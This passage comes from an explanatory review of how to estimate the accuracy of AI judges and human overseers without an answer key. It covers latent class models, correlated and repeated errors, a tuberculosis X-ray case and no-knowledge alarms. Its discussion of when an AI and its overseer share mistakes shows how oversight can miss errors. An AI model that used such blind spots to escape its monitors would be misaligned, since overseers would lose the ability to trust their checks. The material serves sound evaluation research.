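The majority vote makes the humans look more accurate than they are, because each of them helps to decide it. As the algorithm's estimate of the AI's accuracy rises above its estimates for the humans, it gives the humans' joint vote less weight. The last steps are small, and Dawid and Skene describe the technique as "slow but sure". "Sure" means that it will reach a maximum of the likelihood, but that might be the mirror image or a local peak lower than the best one, so analysts often try several starting points.

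The final column also shows that the scores depend on how the probabilities are used. If a team fits the model, records the likelier answer for each case as if it were certain, and scores everyone against those answers, the humans' scores go back up to 85% and 77%, because the likelier answer in this example is always the majority's.

*STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) keeps the probabilities instead. It fits confusion matrices in nearly the same way, but gives each AI response its expected credit. If a correct response is worth one point and a partly correct response half a point, then a response with a 70% chance of being correct, a 20% chance of being partly correct and a 10% chance of being wrong earns 0.8. An AI system's score is the average credit across its responses.

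The aim is for rankings not to depend on which annotators took part, though a stable ranking can still be wrong. Bonagiri and colleagues removed annotators at random from a set of chatbot responses rated by 65 annotators, where only 17% of the ratings were unanimous. Expected credit gave the most stable rankings and majority vote the least stable. On two datasets with more agreement, all the methods were perfectly stable. On a small medical dataset, expected credit was slightly less stable than the alternatives. In simulations with known answers, the ordinary Dawid–Skene method had lower error than expected credit, and both beat majority vote.

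### Hard cases and repeated answers

A judge's confusion matrix applies equally to every case, but some cases are harder than others. If a sarcastic message misleads all the judges, their errors will coincide more often than the statistical model predicts, and it will count some of that agreement as accuracy. GLAD, an early remedy, replaces the confusion matrix with one number for each judge's ability and another for each case's difficulty. Egami and Shin instead let error rates vary with observable features, such as a text's length, language or writing style. They also suggest measuring a case's difficulty by how much a group of AI models disagrees about it, as long as those models don't also serve as judges in the main analysis.

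Asking the AI how hard a case is seems less promising. Zhang and Martinez had models rate each item's difficulty from one to five, but the ratings were only weakly related to the models' errors. Adjusting for the ratings removed less than 15% of the excess variation in error rates for four of the six models with usable data, and at most 35% for the other two.

Difficulty causes a bigger problem when the judges are repeated answers from one AI. Since three judges are enough in theory, an analyst might ask the same model ten times and count the answers as ten judges. Zhang and Martinez tested this with 52,500 judgements. Seven AI models decided whether responses to 250 reasoning questions matched the correct answer, judging each response ten times under each of three versions of the prompt. Human labels provided an answer key, which the latent class models did not use.

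The repeated answers were strongly correlated. If ρ is the correlation between two answers to the same item, among items with the same true answer, then N answers are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For one model with eight billion parameters, ρ was 0.71, so ten answers were worth 1.35. Asking forever would raise this only to 1/ρ, or 1.41. Across all the models and prompts on the easier questions, ten answers were worth between 1.07 and 1.81.

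The standard model treats this repetition as evidence of accuracy. A judge that gives the same answer ten times out of ten looks nearly perfect if its answers are assumed to be independent, but it may be repeating one mistake. The standard model underestimated the total error rate (the share of incorrect responses accepted plus the share of correct responses rejected) in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and question set, typically by 0.31. Its 95% intervals for the share of incorrect responses accepted never contained the true figure.

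Zhang and Martinez propose a beta-binomial latent class model, which adds ρ as another unknown. Each item has its own probability of being accepted, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for values between 0 and 1. Its mean is the judge's usual acceptance rate for correct or incorrect responses, and ρ controls how much items vary around that mean. With ρ unknown, three or four answers per item are no longer enough, but in theory five nearly always are.

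On the easier questions, the new model's 95% intervals for the share of incorrect responses accepted contained the true value in 90% of settings. But they were about twelve times as wide, averaging 53 percentage points. Intervals that wide often leave it unclear whether the AI is good or bad.

Correlation also makes the new model underestimate the error rate. In simulations where the total error rate was 0.25 and each item had ten answers, the average estimate was about 0.15 when the correlation ρ was 0.75 and about 0.06 when it was 0.9. Many of the real models had correlations in this range. The estimate depends only on how the ten answers to each item split. If a model always repeats itself, a consistent mistake looks the same as a consistent right answer however many times it answers, so an answer from a different judge is much more valuable than another from the same one.

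The method worked best with judges that separated correct responses from incorrect ones well. When a judge accepted correct responses at least 80 percentage points more often than incorrect ones, the estimated probabilities ranked a correct response above an incorrect one about 96% of the time. When the gap was below 20 points, they did no better than chance. Labelling a few items by hand made the estimated share of correct responses much more accurate for the weak judges, but didn't help identify which unlabelled responses were correct.

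### When quality is a matter of degree

Many judges rate on a scale, for example by scoring a summary from one to five. The Dawid–Skene method treats the five scores as separate categories, so it does not account for a four being closer to a five than to a one. In *AGORA*, Ahn (2026) examines what is lost by ignoring this order and proposes another way to combine the scores of several AI judges.

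AGORA assumes that each item has a quality θ that can take any value. The probability that a judge gives a score of at least k is

σ(αθ − β_k),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The number α measures how strongly the judge's scores respond to quality, so a judge who scores at random has an α near zero and gets almost no weight. The thresholds β_k describe how generous the judge is. On a five-point scale, this takes five numbers for each judge, while a confusion matrix takes 20.

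If quality really is continuous, the Dawid–Skene method has an error that no amount of data can remove, because items in the same category still differ in quality. A summary that is almost good enough for a five will tend to get high scores from every judge, so the judges' scores stay related even within a category, which violates conditional independence. Ahn measures accuracy by the squared correlation between estimated and true quality, where 1 is perfect. In one simulated setting with a five-point scale, the permanent loss in accuracy relative to the best possible estimate was 0.004 with five judges and 0.055 with 40. The loss grows because adding judges makes the best possible estimate more precise, and five categories are too coarse to match that precision.

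The number of items needed matters more in practice. Ahn also considered the case where quality comes in separate levels, so that both methods are correct. With two levels, as in yes-or-no questions, they perform equally well. In the simulated settings with three levels, the Dawid–Skene method eventually needed about 3.6 times as many items as a version of AGORA to reach the same accuracy. With five levels, it needed 12 times as many.

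Ahn then compared the methods on human-rated summaries, chatbot replies and translations, using 100 random panels of five AI judges. The table gives the average rank correlation with the human ratings.

| | Plain average | Dawid–Skene | AGORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 50 items | 0.518 | 0.514 | 0.545 |
| Summaries, all 1,600 | 0.543 | 0.561 | 0.568 |
| Chatbot replies, 50 items | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.728 |
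| Chatbot replies, all 360 | 0.703 | 0.717 | 0.729 |
| Translations, 50 items | 0.441 | 0.420 | 0.450 |
| Translations, all 19,725 | 0.434 | 0.438 | 0.439 |

With 50 items, the Dawid–Skene method did worse than averaging the scores because it had too little data to fill in its tables. With all the items, it beat the average and narrowed AGORA's lead. AGORA came first in every row, but its gains are modest, and Ahn warns that AGORA inherits any bias that all the judges share.

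### Several imperfect labels in place of an answer key

People often want error rates so they can correct a later calculation. A researcher might use AI to label thousands of complaints and then study which ones officials conceal. Even labels that are 90% accurate can distort the result if the mistakes are more common in some kinds of complaint than in others. The usual correction requires experts to label a random sample. Egami and Shin's method, published in August 2026, uses three or more imperfect labels instead.

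They first fit a latent class model to estimate each labeller's error rates, which can vary with the features of the text. They then convert each label, recorded as 1 for yes and 0 for no, into

M = (label − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate).

For a labeller with 90% sensitivity and a 10% false alarm rate, a "yes" becomes 1.125 and a "no" becomes −0.125. Cases that are truly positive then average 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125, which is 1, and cases that are truly negative average 0.1 × 1.125 − 0.9 × 0.125, which is 0. The labeller's errors therefore cancel out over many cases, although the value for any single case may be far off.

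This works only if the estimated error rates are right, so Egami and Shin combine three labellers in a way that makes small mistakes matter less:

M₁M₂ + M₁M₃ + M₂M₃ − 2M₁M₂M₃.

If the estimated rates are slightly wrong, so that true positives average 1.1 on each M instead of 1, the combination averages 3 × 1.1² − 2 × 1.1³, or 0.968. This reduces a 10% error to about 3%. The researcher uses the combined value in place of the true label in the later analysis.

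Egami and Shin first tested the method on 12,973 political adverts, using simulated labellers that satisfied conditional independence by design. They estimated a coefficient for how much more likely adverts on Facebook were to promote a candidate than those on television. Its true value was 1.314. A majority vote of the three best labellers overestimated it by 0.186 on average, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 1.8% of the time. The new method was off by 0.002, and its intervals contained the true value 94.8% of the time. With 15 labellers, the majority vote's intervals still contained the true value only 53.8% of the time.

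The second test was harder, because it used labels from real models and nothing guaranteed that their errors were independent. The question was whether, among 1,412 online complaints in China, those that accused local officials of wrongdoing were less likely to be reported to higher authorities. GPT-4.1, GPT-4 and Llama 4 labelled the complaints. Experts had also labelled all of them, so Egami and Shin could check the results.

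| Labels used | Estimated coefficient | How often the 95% interval contained the expert result |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, all complaints | −1.039 | – |
| One AI model at a time | −1.869 to −0.388 | 15% to 57% |
| Three AI models, new method | −0.844 | 86% |
| AI models plus 500 expert labels | −1.279 | 98% |

The new method was far better than relying on any one model, but its 95% intervals were still too narrow, since they contained the true value only 86% of the time. One possible reason is that two of the three labellers came from the same model family. Egami and Shin note that such models are more likely to make the same mistakes, and recommend treating them as a single judge whose answer is the pair of labels. Doing so here would have left only two judges. With exactly three judges, the data also had no spare quantities that could have revealed the problem.

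They therefore advise choosing judges who make different kinds of errors, which matters more than high accuracy, so a person who is less accurate than the AI models can still be a valuable third judge. But the person has to answer without seeing the models' labels, because a judge who copies the AI adds little more than repeating its answer would. In Shi and colleagues' study, people who saw a model's arguments corrected far fewer of its mistakes.

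If conditional independence is in serious doubt, Egami and Shin recommend collecting some expert labels. Even a small random sample lets a researcher test whether the judges' errors are related, though it could easily miss a weak relationship. The researcher can also use the sample to correct the final estimate, by starting with the imperfect labels for every case and using the expert labels to measure how far off they are on average. The corrected estimate relies on the experts being right, but not on the judges' errors being independent.

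## What happens when the AI and its overseers make the same mistakes?

A latent class model that assumes independent errors overestimates the accuracy of judges who share mistakes, just as it does for an AI that repeats its own mistakes. It can also underestimate a better judge's accuracy, because it counts that judge's disagreements with the others as errors.

Suppose two AIs are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and a human is right on 90%. The human's errors are unrelated to the AIs', but the AIs share most of theirs. Both AIs are wrong on 15% of questions, and each is wrong on another 5% that the other gets right. The AIs therefore agree with each other 90% of the time, and each agrees with the human 74% of the time. The formula for recovering three accuracies from three agreement rates then wrongly ranks both AIs as more accurate than the human.

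| | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Each AI | 80% | 95% |
| Human | 90% | 77% |

When both AIs contradict the human, they are wrong 64% of the time, but the estimated rate is only 1%. With only three judges, no one could detect this underestimate from the agreement rates.

### An X-ray AI in South Africa

*Evaluation of tuberculosis diagnostic test accuracy using Bayesian latent class analysis* (Keter, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reports something similar with real data from a health survey in rural KwaZulu-Natal, where 4,976 people with a symptom or an abnormal chest X-ray had their sputum tested for tuberculosis. The researchers put six indicators into one model: any reported symptom, any abnormality a radiologist saw on the X-ray, the results from two versions of an X-ray AI called CAD4TB, a genetic test, and a culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow the bacteria.

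They first assumed that errors were independent, then allowed some to be related among people with tuberculosis, and then among people without it too. The table gives sensitivity followed by specificity for five of the indicators.

| | Independent errors | Related among the sick only | Related among sick and healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 90.4%, 79.3% | 87.2%, 80.1% | 83.1%, 66.8% |
| Older AI | 84.6%, 94.4% | 79.4%, 94.8% | 79.1%, 80.1% |
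| Newer AI | 88.2%, 98.4% | 83.0%, 98.9% | 79.7%, 82.6% |
| Genetic test | 11.7%, 100% | 5.1%, 99.4% | 60.0%, 99.3% |
| Culture | 11.5%, 99.8% | 5.6%, 99.9% | 76.1%, 99.9% |
| Prevalence of tuberculosis | 18.6% | 20.5% | 1.1% |

The first model's hidden class seems to have been people with abnormal-looking X-rays rather than people with tuberculosis. Its prevalence of 18.6% means about 926 people, which is close to the number flagged by the newer AI (898) and the older one (1,028). Only 75 people had a positive result on either laboratory test. By the model's estimates, the hidden class contained more than nine in ten of the people whom the newer AI flagged.

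Three of the six indicators came from the same X-ray. Pneumonia, chronic lung disease and past tuberculosis can all make lungs look abnormal, so the radiologist and both versions of the AI often wrongly flagged the same people. If their errors had been independent, that much agreement could only have meant that these people were ill. Most of them tested negative in the laboratory, so on that assumption the laboratory tests appeared to miss nearly nine cases in ten.

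Allowing for related errors only among the sick didn't help, because false alarms happen among people without the disease, and it made the estimates for the laboratory tests even worse. The estimated prevalence fell to 1.1% only when the researchers also allowed for related errors among healthy people in the symptoms, the radiologist's readings and the two AIs' readings.

The first and third models support very different levels of trust in the AI. The first model's estimates imply that about 93% of the newer AI's flags in this group were correct, and the third model's imply about 5%.

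There was no answer key here either, so the case for the third model rests partly on outside knowledge. Its prevalence estimate is close to published estimates of about 0.8% for the wider population, and earlier studies put the sensitivity of culture between 73% and 95%. But Keter and colleagues had built some of this knowledge into the model as prior assumptions, for example that culture is negative for about 99.9% of people without tuberculosis and detects about 80% of the cases that the genetic test misses. The agreement with earlier studies is therefore not fully independent evidence.

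In another dataset from the same paper, the mistake made the laboratory tests look better. Of five tests on 749 children in hospital in Cape Town, three used sputum and only one used an X-ray. Assuming independence gave culture, one of the sputum tests, a sensitivity of 99.9%. The paper's preferred model put it at 88.0%, with wide uncertainty (62% to 98%). In the other dataset, where three of the six indicators came from X-rays, the same assumption made culture look nearly useless.

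### Ways to model shared errors

The most direct repair is to add a covariance for each pair of judges. If two judges have sensitivities s₁ and s₂, independence implies that both flag a threat with probability s₁s₂. The repaired model uses

s₁s₂ + c,

where c is positive if the judges tend to catch and miss the same threats. Harmless messages need a separate c, so every pair adds two unknowns. Four judges leave six spare quantities in the data, but they form six pairs, which would need twelve. The analyst therefore has to decide in advance which judges are likely to err together.

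A random effects model, also called a latent trait model, instead gives each case a hidden score γ in addition to its true answer. For X-rays, γ might represent how scarred the lungs look. Judge j flags the case with probability

Φ(a_j + b_jγ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability. The number a_j sets how readily the judge flags cases, and b_j sets how strongly the judge responds to γ. Both can differ between positive and negative cases. Judges with large values of b tend to go wrong together. This takes few extra numbers, but it is rigid. If X-ray readers share one kind of error and laboratory tests share another, a single γ that links the judges within each group also has to link the two groups.

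The multivariate probit model removes that restriction. Each judge has a hidden score for each case and flags the case if the score is above zero. The scores follow a joint normal distribution with a separate correlation for each pair of judges, in both positive and negative cases. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) uses the same idea to describe how language models' errors overlap. The probit model has as many correlations to estimate as the covariance method has covariances, so it usually needs prior assumptions about the size of the correlations.

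*Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* (Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues, 2025) compared the last two methods on simulated data, where the true accuracies were known. The multivariate probit model did best overall. The latent trait model did acceptably on data that followed its own assumptions, but it failed when correlations varied a lot between pairs of tests, and was sometimes worse than assuming independence. The independence model did badly with most kinds of related errors. But when tests had high sensitivity, a model could estimate accuracy well even if it got the correlations wrong.

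### A good fit can still give the wrong accuracy

A simulation can't show which pattern of errors real judges follow, and real data often can't either. In a 2004 paper, the statisticians Paul Albert and Lori Dodd warned that models with different assumptions about how errors depend on one another can fit the same data almost equally well but give different estimates of accuracy.

The South African data come close to this. Deviance, a measure of fit on which lower is better, was 5,205.7 for the independence model, 5,025.0 when errors could be related among the sick, and 5,017.3 when they could also be related among the healthy. The last two models fit almost equally well, but the second puts prevalence at 20.5% and the third at 1.1%. Another measure, based on how well each model predicted the number of people with each pattern of results, favoured the third model more clearly. But an analyst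 who had stopped at the second model would have had a worse estimate of prevalence despite a large improvement in fit.

*When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) explains that these models often overstate accuracy because the hidden class a model finds may not be the one the analyst cares about. In one of the paper's examples, researchers could compare the model's estimates with a reference standard for 666 people who took three hearing tests.

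| Hearing test | False alarm rate, reference standard | False alarm rate, model | Missed cases, reference standard | Missed cases, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 13% | 34% | 16% |
| 2 | 36% | 13% | 38% | 24% |
| 3 | 54% | 31% | 25% | 10% |

In another example, 954 university graduates answered three differently worded questions about whether they had ever received a poor grade. According to university records, two of the questions missed about a quarter of the graduates who had. The model estimated that these questions missed only 1% to 2%. Someone who forgets or hides a bad grade in one answer will probably do so in the next, and the model treats that consistency as accuracy.

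Spencer builds on a 1988 result by John Uebersax, which follows from a short argument. The model mistakenly puts some truly negative cases in its positive class. If a judge flags cases in that class more often than cases in the negative class, the misplaced cases raise the judge's true false alarm rate above the model's estimate. The same reasoning applies to missed positives.

But this result holds only if, within each of the model's classes, the true answer gives no further information about how the judges will respond. Culture breaks this condition in the tuberculosis study, because among people with abnormal X-rays, those who had tuberculosis were much more likely to have a positive culture. The human in the three-judge example breaks it too. A latent class model can therefore overestimate the accuracy of judges who err together and underestimate the accuracy of a judge who doesn't share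 their errors.

### Where shared errors come from

The simplest source of shared mistakes is that some cases are hard for everyone. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2023), in *Testing Conventional Wisdom (of the Crowd)*, looked for such cases in seven sets of yes-or-no labels from online workers, all with known answers. Among cases with the same right answer, they compared accuracy on the harder and easier halves, then repeated the comparison after randomly shuffling which case each response belonged to. For one category of bird photographs, the real gap was 27 percentage points, and the largest gap in 999 shuffles was 17.

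In a study of seven datasets, researchers found strong evidence that difficulty varied within a category in three datasets, moderate evidence in two and weak evidence in two. The standard Dawid–Skene model, which ignores this variation, still gave the best fit for three of the seven. Assuming that workers make mistakes independently may therefore be a reasonable approximation for some tasks but not others. The researchers did not directly test whether particular pairs of workers made the same mistakes.

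When two language models both get a question wrong, they tend to give the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this on multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, a pair that both answered incorrectly gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company matched more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

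Shared mistakes distort the results when one model grades another. If the judge and a weaker model give the same wrong answer, the judge marks it as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves.

Two papers estimate how much evidence a panel of AI judges provides, using the same formula that converts the number of repeated answers from one model into an equivalent number of independent answers. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), the judges chose the better of two chatbot responses. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), they decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

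| Panel | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, each with two prompts | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: three leading models from different companies | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Kohli: nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |

Kohli's nine models all agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The Dawid–Skene method did not fix the problem. It got 70.7% of the items right, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote. On a different reasoning task, it slightly beat the majority vote.

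An answer counts as "wrong" here if it differs from the majority of 100 human annotators, so some of the unanimous errors may be defensible readings. But ambiguity can't fully explain the shared errors, because even on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

Choosing models from different companies seems to do very little to prevent shared mistakes. The three most strongly correlated pairs in Kohli's panel each came from two different companies. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three of Google's. The average was only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the larger panel's majority vote was right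 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for three leading models alone.

Some of the correlation between the best models' errors could come from wrong labels in the answer key. The three leading models were marked right on about 92% of the pairs. If 4% of the labels were wrong, three such judges with independent mistakes would appear to have an error correlation of about 0.43, because each bad label would usually count against all of them. Their correlation with the small models would be only about 0.1, which is close to the published pattern. Hossain and colleagues checked that item difficulty, as measured by the small models, did not explain the correlation, but this check would not rule out bad labels. They say their experiment doesn't identify the cause.

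Forecasts avoid this problem because events show which answers were right. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that three models' errors on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while earlier work found that 0.1 to 0.3 was typical among human forecasters. But a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, so some of this correlation would remain even if the models reasoned independently.

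A low average correlation between judges' votes doesn't always mean that the judges make independent mistakes. Hossain and colleagues altered the labels in one dataset so that the judges most influenced by the order of the responses were wrong together more often. The average correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, but the accuracy of the panel's most strongly supported decisions also fell, to 79%.

### Five AI markers against the human mark

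*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) examines cases where all the AI judges disagreed with the human mark. Five models from five companies marked 1,151 answers that an older model, GPT-3.5, had written to school and textbook physics questions. The human mark was normally the majority verdict of three markers, who could see the official answer. The models marked every answer three times: without a solution, with the correct one, and with one the researchers had deliberately corrupted.

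The researchers then picked out the most extreme disagreements.

| What the models saw | All five gave full marks, human mark was zero | All five gave zero, human mark was full |
|---|---|---|
| No solution | 13 | 9 |
| Correct solution | 2 | 12 |
| Corrupted solution | not examined | 5 |

The five cases with a corrupted solution give the clearest evidence of who was right, because the researchers had planted the error. All five models rejected a correct answer that did not match the false solution. Relying on the same faulty reference is therefore another way judges can all be wrong at once, even if different companies made them.

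In the other cases, Yeadon and colleagues read the answers themselves and generally sided with the human markers. The markers were sometimes plainly right. One question asked how much longer a 100-metre football pitch is than a 100-yard one. The official answer was 9.4 yards, and all five models gave zero to an answer of 9.361 yards, which is the same figure before rounding.

Two of their other examples are less convincing. One question asked for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool. The models accepted about 4.2 million newtons, the force from the water alone. The official answer of 28 million also includes air pressure. The word "total" favours the official answer, but a physicist could reasonably read the question either way.

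In the other example, someone pushes a cork 2 cm wide into a full jug of wine. The official answer is 5,760 newtons, and the models accepted about 5,882. The researchers say the accepted answer is the force on the base of the jug, not the force on the cork. But 5,760 newtons is roughly the weight of 590 kg, an implausible force on a cork that size, and it is only 2% less than the answer the models accepted. The official figure may also be the force on the base, in which case the five models were right to accept their answer and the human mark was wrong.

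Nobody outside the research team judged these disputes. The study therefore showed that five models can unanimously contradict a human majority and be wrong, but not how often the models were wrong in such cases.

Yeadon and colleagues also calculated that sending a human the 20% of answers on which the models' marks varied most would catch 59% of the total marking error on these questions. But if all five models gave an answer the same wrong mark, that answer would be among the last the human saw.

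## What can disagreement prove without assumptions about how errors are related?

The estimates in the last two sections depend on assumptions about how judges' errors are related. In the tuberculosis study, changing these assumptions lowered the estimated prevalence from 20.5% to 1.1%. Other conclusions follow from counting, without such assumptions, so they hold even when judges make the same mistakes. However, they give minimums and ranges instead of single figures.

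### Counting the errors

Suppose an AI and its overseer differ on 20 of 100 yes-or-no cases. Exactly one of them is wrong in each dispute, so they made at least 20 errors between them, and one of them made at least ten. The answers alone don't show which one, because the AI could have made all 20 of the errors in the disputed cases or none of them. Both could also be right on all of the other 80 cases or wrong on all of them, so even complete agreement doesn't rule out errors. With more than two possible answers, the minimum of 20 still holds, since at most one side can be right in each dispute.

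Madani, Pennock and Flake, in *Co-Validation*, derive a slightly stronger minimum for two models that the same method has trained on separate random samples. If the models disagree on a share d of cases, the method's average error rate is at least

(1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2.

For d = 20%, this minimum is 11.3%, compared with an average of 10% from simple counting. The actual error rate can be higher. For example, a method that always produces models that give the same fixed answer will never show disagreement, however often that answer is wrong.

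Knowing something about one judge gives a maximum too. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, use the same identity as before, in which agreement equals 1 − a − h + 2c. The shared error rate c can't be negative or larger than either judge's own error rate, so the AI's error rate a must satisfy

|d − h| ≤ a ≤ d + h.

In the first example, the AI and the overseer disagreed on 12% of the messages, and the overseer was wrong on 7%. The AI's error rate therefore had to be between 5% and 19%. The actual rate was 11%. A team that knew the disagreement rate, and knew only that the overseer was wrong on at most 7% of the messages, would get the same range.

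### Alarms that need no answer key

A team could check whether all the judges could be accurate enough, without estimating how accurate they are. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) describes an alarm based on this check. The user sets a minimum accuracy that every judge must reach on every type of case. For every possible set of totals for the answer key, a program then calculates which scores the judges could have had. If none of these totals would let every judge reach the minimum, at least one judge must be below it. *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) describes an earlier version for yes-or-no questions, in which the judges can be people or machines.

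The main example uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which judges read two chatbot replies and choose the better one or call a tie. One judge is GPT-4 and the other is the combined vote of the researchers who created the benchmark.

| Judge | First reply better | Second reply better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 18 | 3 |

Suppose the requirement is 50% accuracy on each of the three answers, and the correct answer is "first" for eight comparisons, "second" for nine and "tie" for eight. GPT-4 called only three ties, so it was right on at most three of the eight ties, or 38%, and fails. The program checks all 351 ways to divide the 25 comparisons among the three answers. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that any requirement above 46% sets off the alarm.

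However, the published counts don't support that figure. For both judges to reach an accuracy of x on every type of case, the answer key can contain at most 4/x firsts, 10/x seconds and 3/x ties, because one of the judges gave those answers only four, ten and three times. These add up to 17/x, which must be at least 25, so x can be as high as 68%. With whole numbers, the limit is two thirds, and this answer key reaches it:

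| Right answer | Number in the key | Researchers right | GPT-4 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reply better | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Second reply better | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| Tie | 4 | 4 | 3 |

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) also gives more detailed counts for each pair of answers, and the key fits those too. The judges differed on nine comparisons, so they must have made at least nine errors, and under this key they made exactly nine. These data therefore justify an alarm only when the requirement is above about 67%.

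This makes the alarm much less sensitive than it first seemed. The researchers were right on only one of four firsts and GPT-4 on only one of seven ties, judged by the majority vote of other human experts. Both fail a 50% requirement, but a correctly calculated alarm would not go off. In the example with 200 messages, the AI caught 80% of the threats and the overseer 75%, yet the alarm would go off only if the requirement were above about 91%.

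Using the pairs of answers as well as each judge's totals can make the alarm more sensitive. For example, if two judges each answered "first" ten times and "tie" ten times, their totals would match even if they disagreed on every comparison, so only the pairs could set off the alarm.

Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues compare an alarm to a smoke detector because it can signal a problem but can't identify the judge at fault. For example, GPT-4 would fail a 50% requirement if eight of the right answers were ties, and the researchers would fail it if 21 of them were seconds. An alarm also can't catch judges who agree on a wrong answer. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues recommend using enough judges that a few are more likely to fail than all of them at once, though this helps less when the judges share most of their errors.

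The answer key may also be wrong, or the questions may have no right answers. An alarm shows only that no answer key is compatible with the requirement. Corrada-Emmanuel therefore suggests that anyone who builds an answer key from experts' votes should report the highest accuracy that the experts could all have reached. Human experts agree on about 80% of MT-Bench judgements. If two experts disagree on 20% of comparisons and every comparison has a right answer, at least one of them is wrong on 10% or more of the comparisons.

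### When both judges accept a false claim

Alarms and counting bounds give little information about mistakes that judges share. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) examines how many of these mistakes can be measured without an answer key.

They define false agreement as the share of false claims that two judges both accept. If the judges accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

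false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. In the example with 200 messages, the claim "this message is harmless" is false for the 20 threats. The AI accepts it for four of them (20%), the overseer accepts it for five (25%), and both accept it for two (10%). Independent errors would give an overlap of 5%, and a correlation of about 0.29 accounts for the other five percentage points.

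Without the correlation, the error rates still set limits:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ false agreement ≤ min(p₁, p₂).

For these messages, false agreement could be between 0% and 20%. At 20%, disagreements would reveal none of the threats the AI missed.

Calculating these limits requires the error rates, which usually means having an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues find a minimum for false agreement without one by asking about each claim and its opposite separately. For example, they ask whether sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two, and separately whether it is larger. Exactly one of the two claims is true, so a model that accepts both has accepted a false claim, and we can tell this without knowing which one is false. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error. The share of pairs on which this happens is the consistency floor, and the rate of false agreement can't be lower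 than that.

Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim. The rate of false agreement is then 10%, and the floor is 6%.

In the other four pairs, the models accept the false claim and reject the true one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a flip. If both models accept "larger" and reject "smaller", their answers are consistent, and they would be correct if sixty-one were larger. Someone who doesn't know which number is larger can't tell a shared flip from two right answers. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no other statistic calculated from the same answers can raise the floor without an assumption about which claims are true.

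The share of pairs in which both models accept the false claim can be no higher than the share in which they accept the same claim. No lower maximum is guaranteed, because the claim they both accept could always be the false one. Suppose they accept the same claim in 90 of 100 pairs, and in 80 of those they both accept only the true claim. The maximum would still be 90%, which is too high to be useful.

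### Results from 15 models

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. They compared the models' yes-or-no answers with the outputs of probes, simple classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. Four of the five datasets had suitable pairs of opposite claims.

| How the researchers read the models | Share of false agreement that the floor proved, by dataset |
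|---|---|
| Models' own answers | 71% to 98% |
| Models' answers, after correcting for a tendency to say yes | 30% to 78% |
| Probes | 5% to 77% |

The floor worked best on the models' own answers because many models said yes so readily that they often accepted both claims in a pair. The researchers had trained the probes on both claims in each pair, which encouraged consistent answers. With one type of probe, on questions about short passages, the floor proved only 5% of the false agreement, while 73% came from shared flips. A low floor may mean that judges share few errors or only that they rarely contradict themselves.

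For typical pairs of models on three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of what both models' corrected answers accepted was false. The proven floor was between 2% and 11%. By comparison, a maximum calculated with the Dawid–Skene method, which assumes independent errors, was too low for 51 of 78 pairs of models on a dataset of film reviews.

The floor also doesn't show which of the remaining agreements are false. Ranking them by the confidence of whichever probe was less confident helped somewhat. False agreements made up about 23% of the least confident tenth, compared with 10% of all claims that both probes accepted.

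Pairing models from different families made surprisingly little difference. The table gives the results for mass-mean probes, which use the difference between a model's average activity on true claims and its average activity on false claims, and for logistic probes, which use logistic regression.

| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
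| Error correlation, logistic probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, mass-mean probe | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| False agreement, logistic probe | 8.4% | 8.9% |

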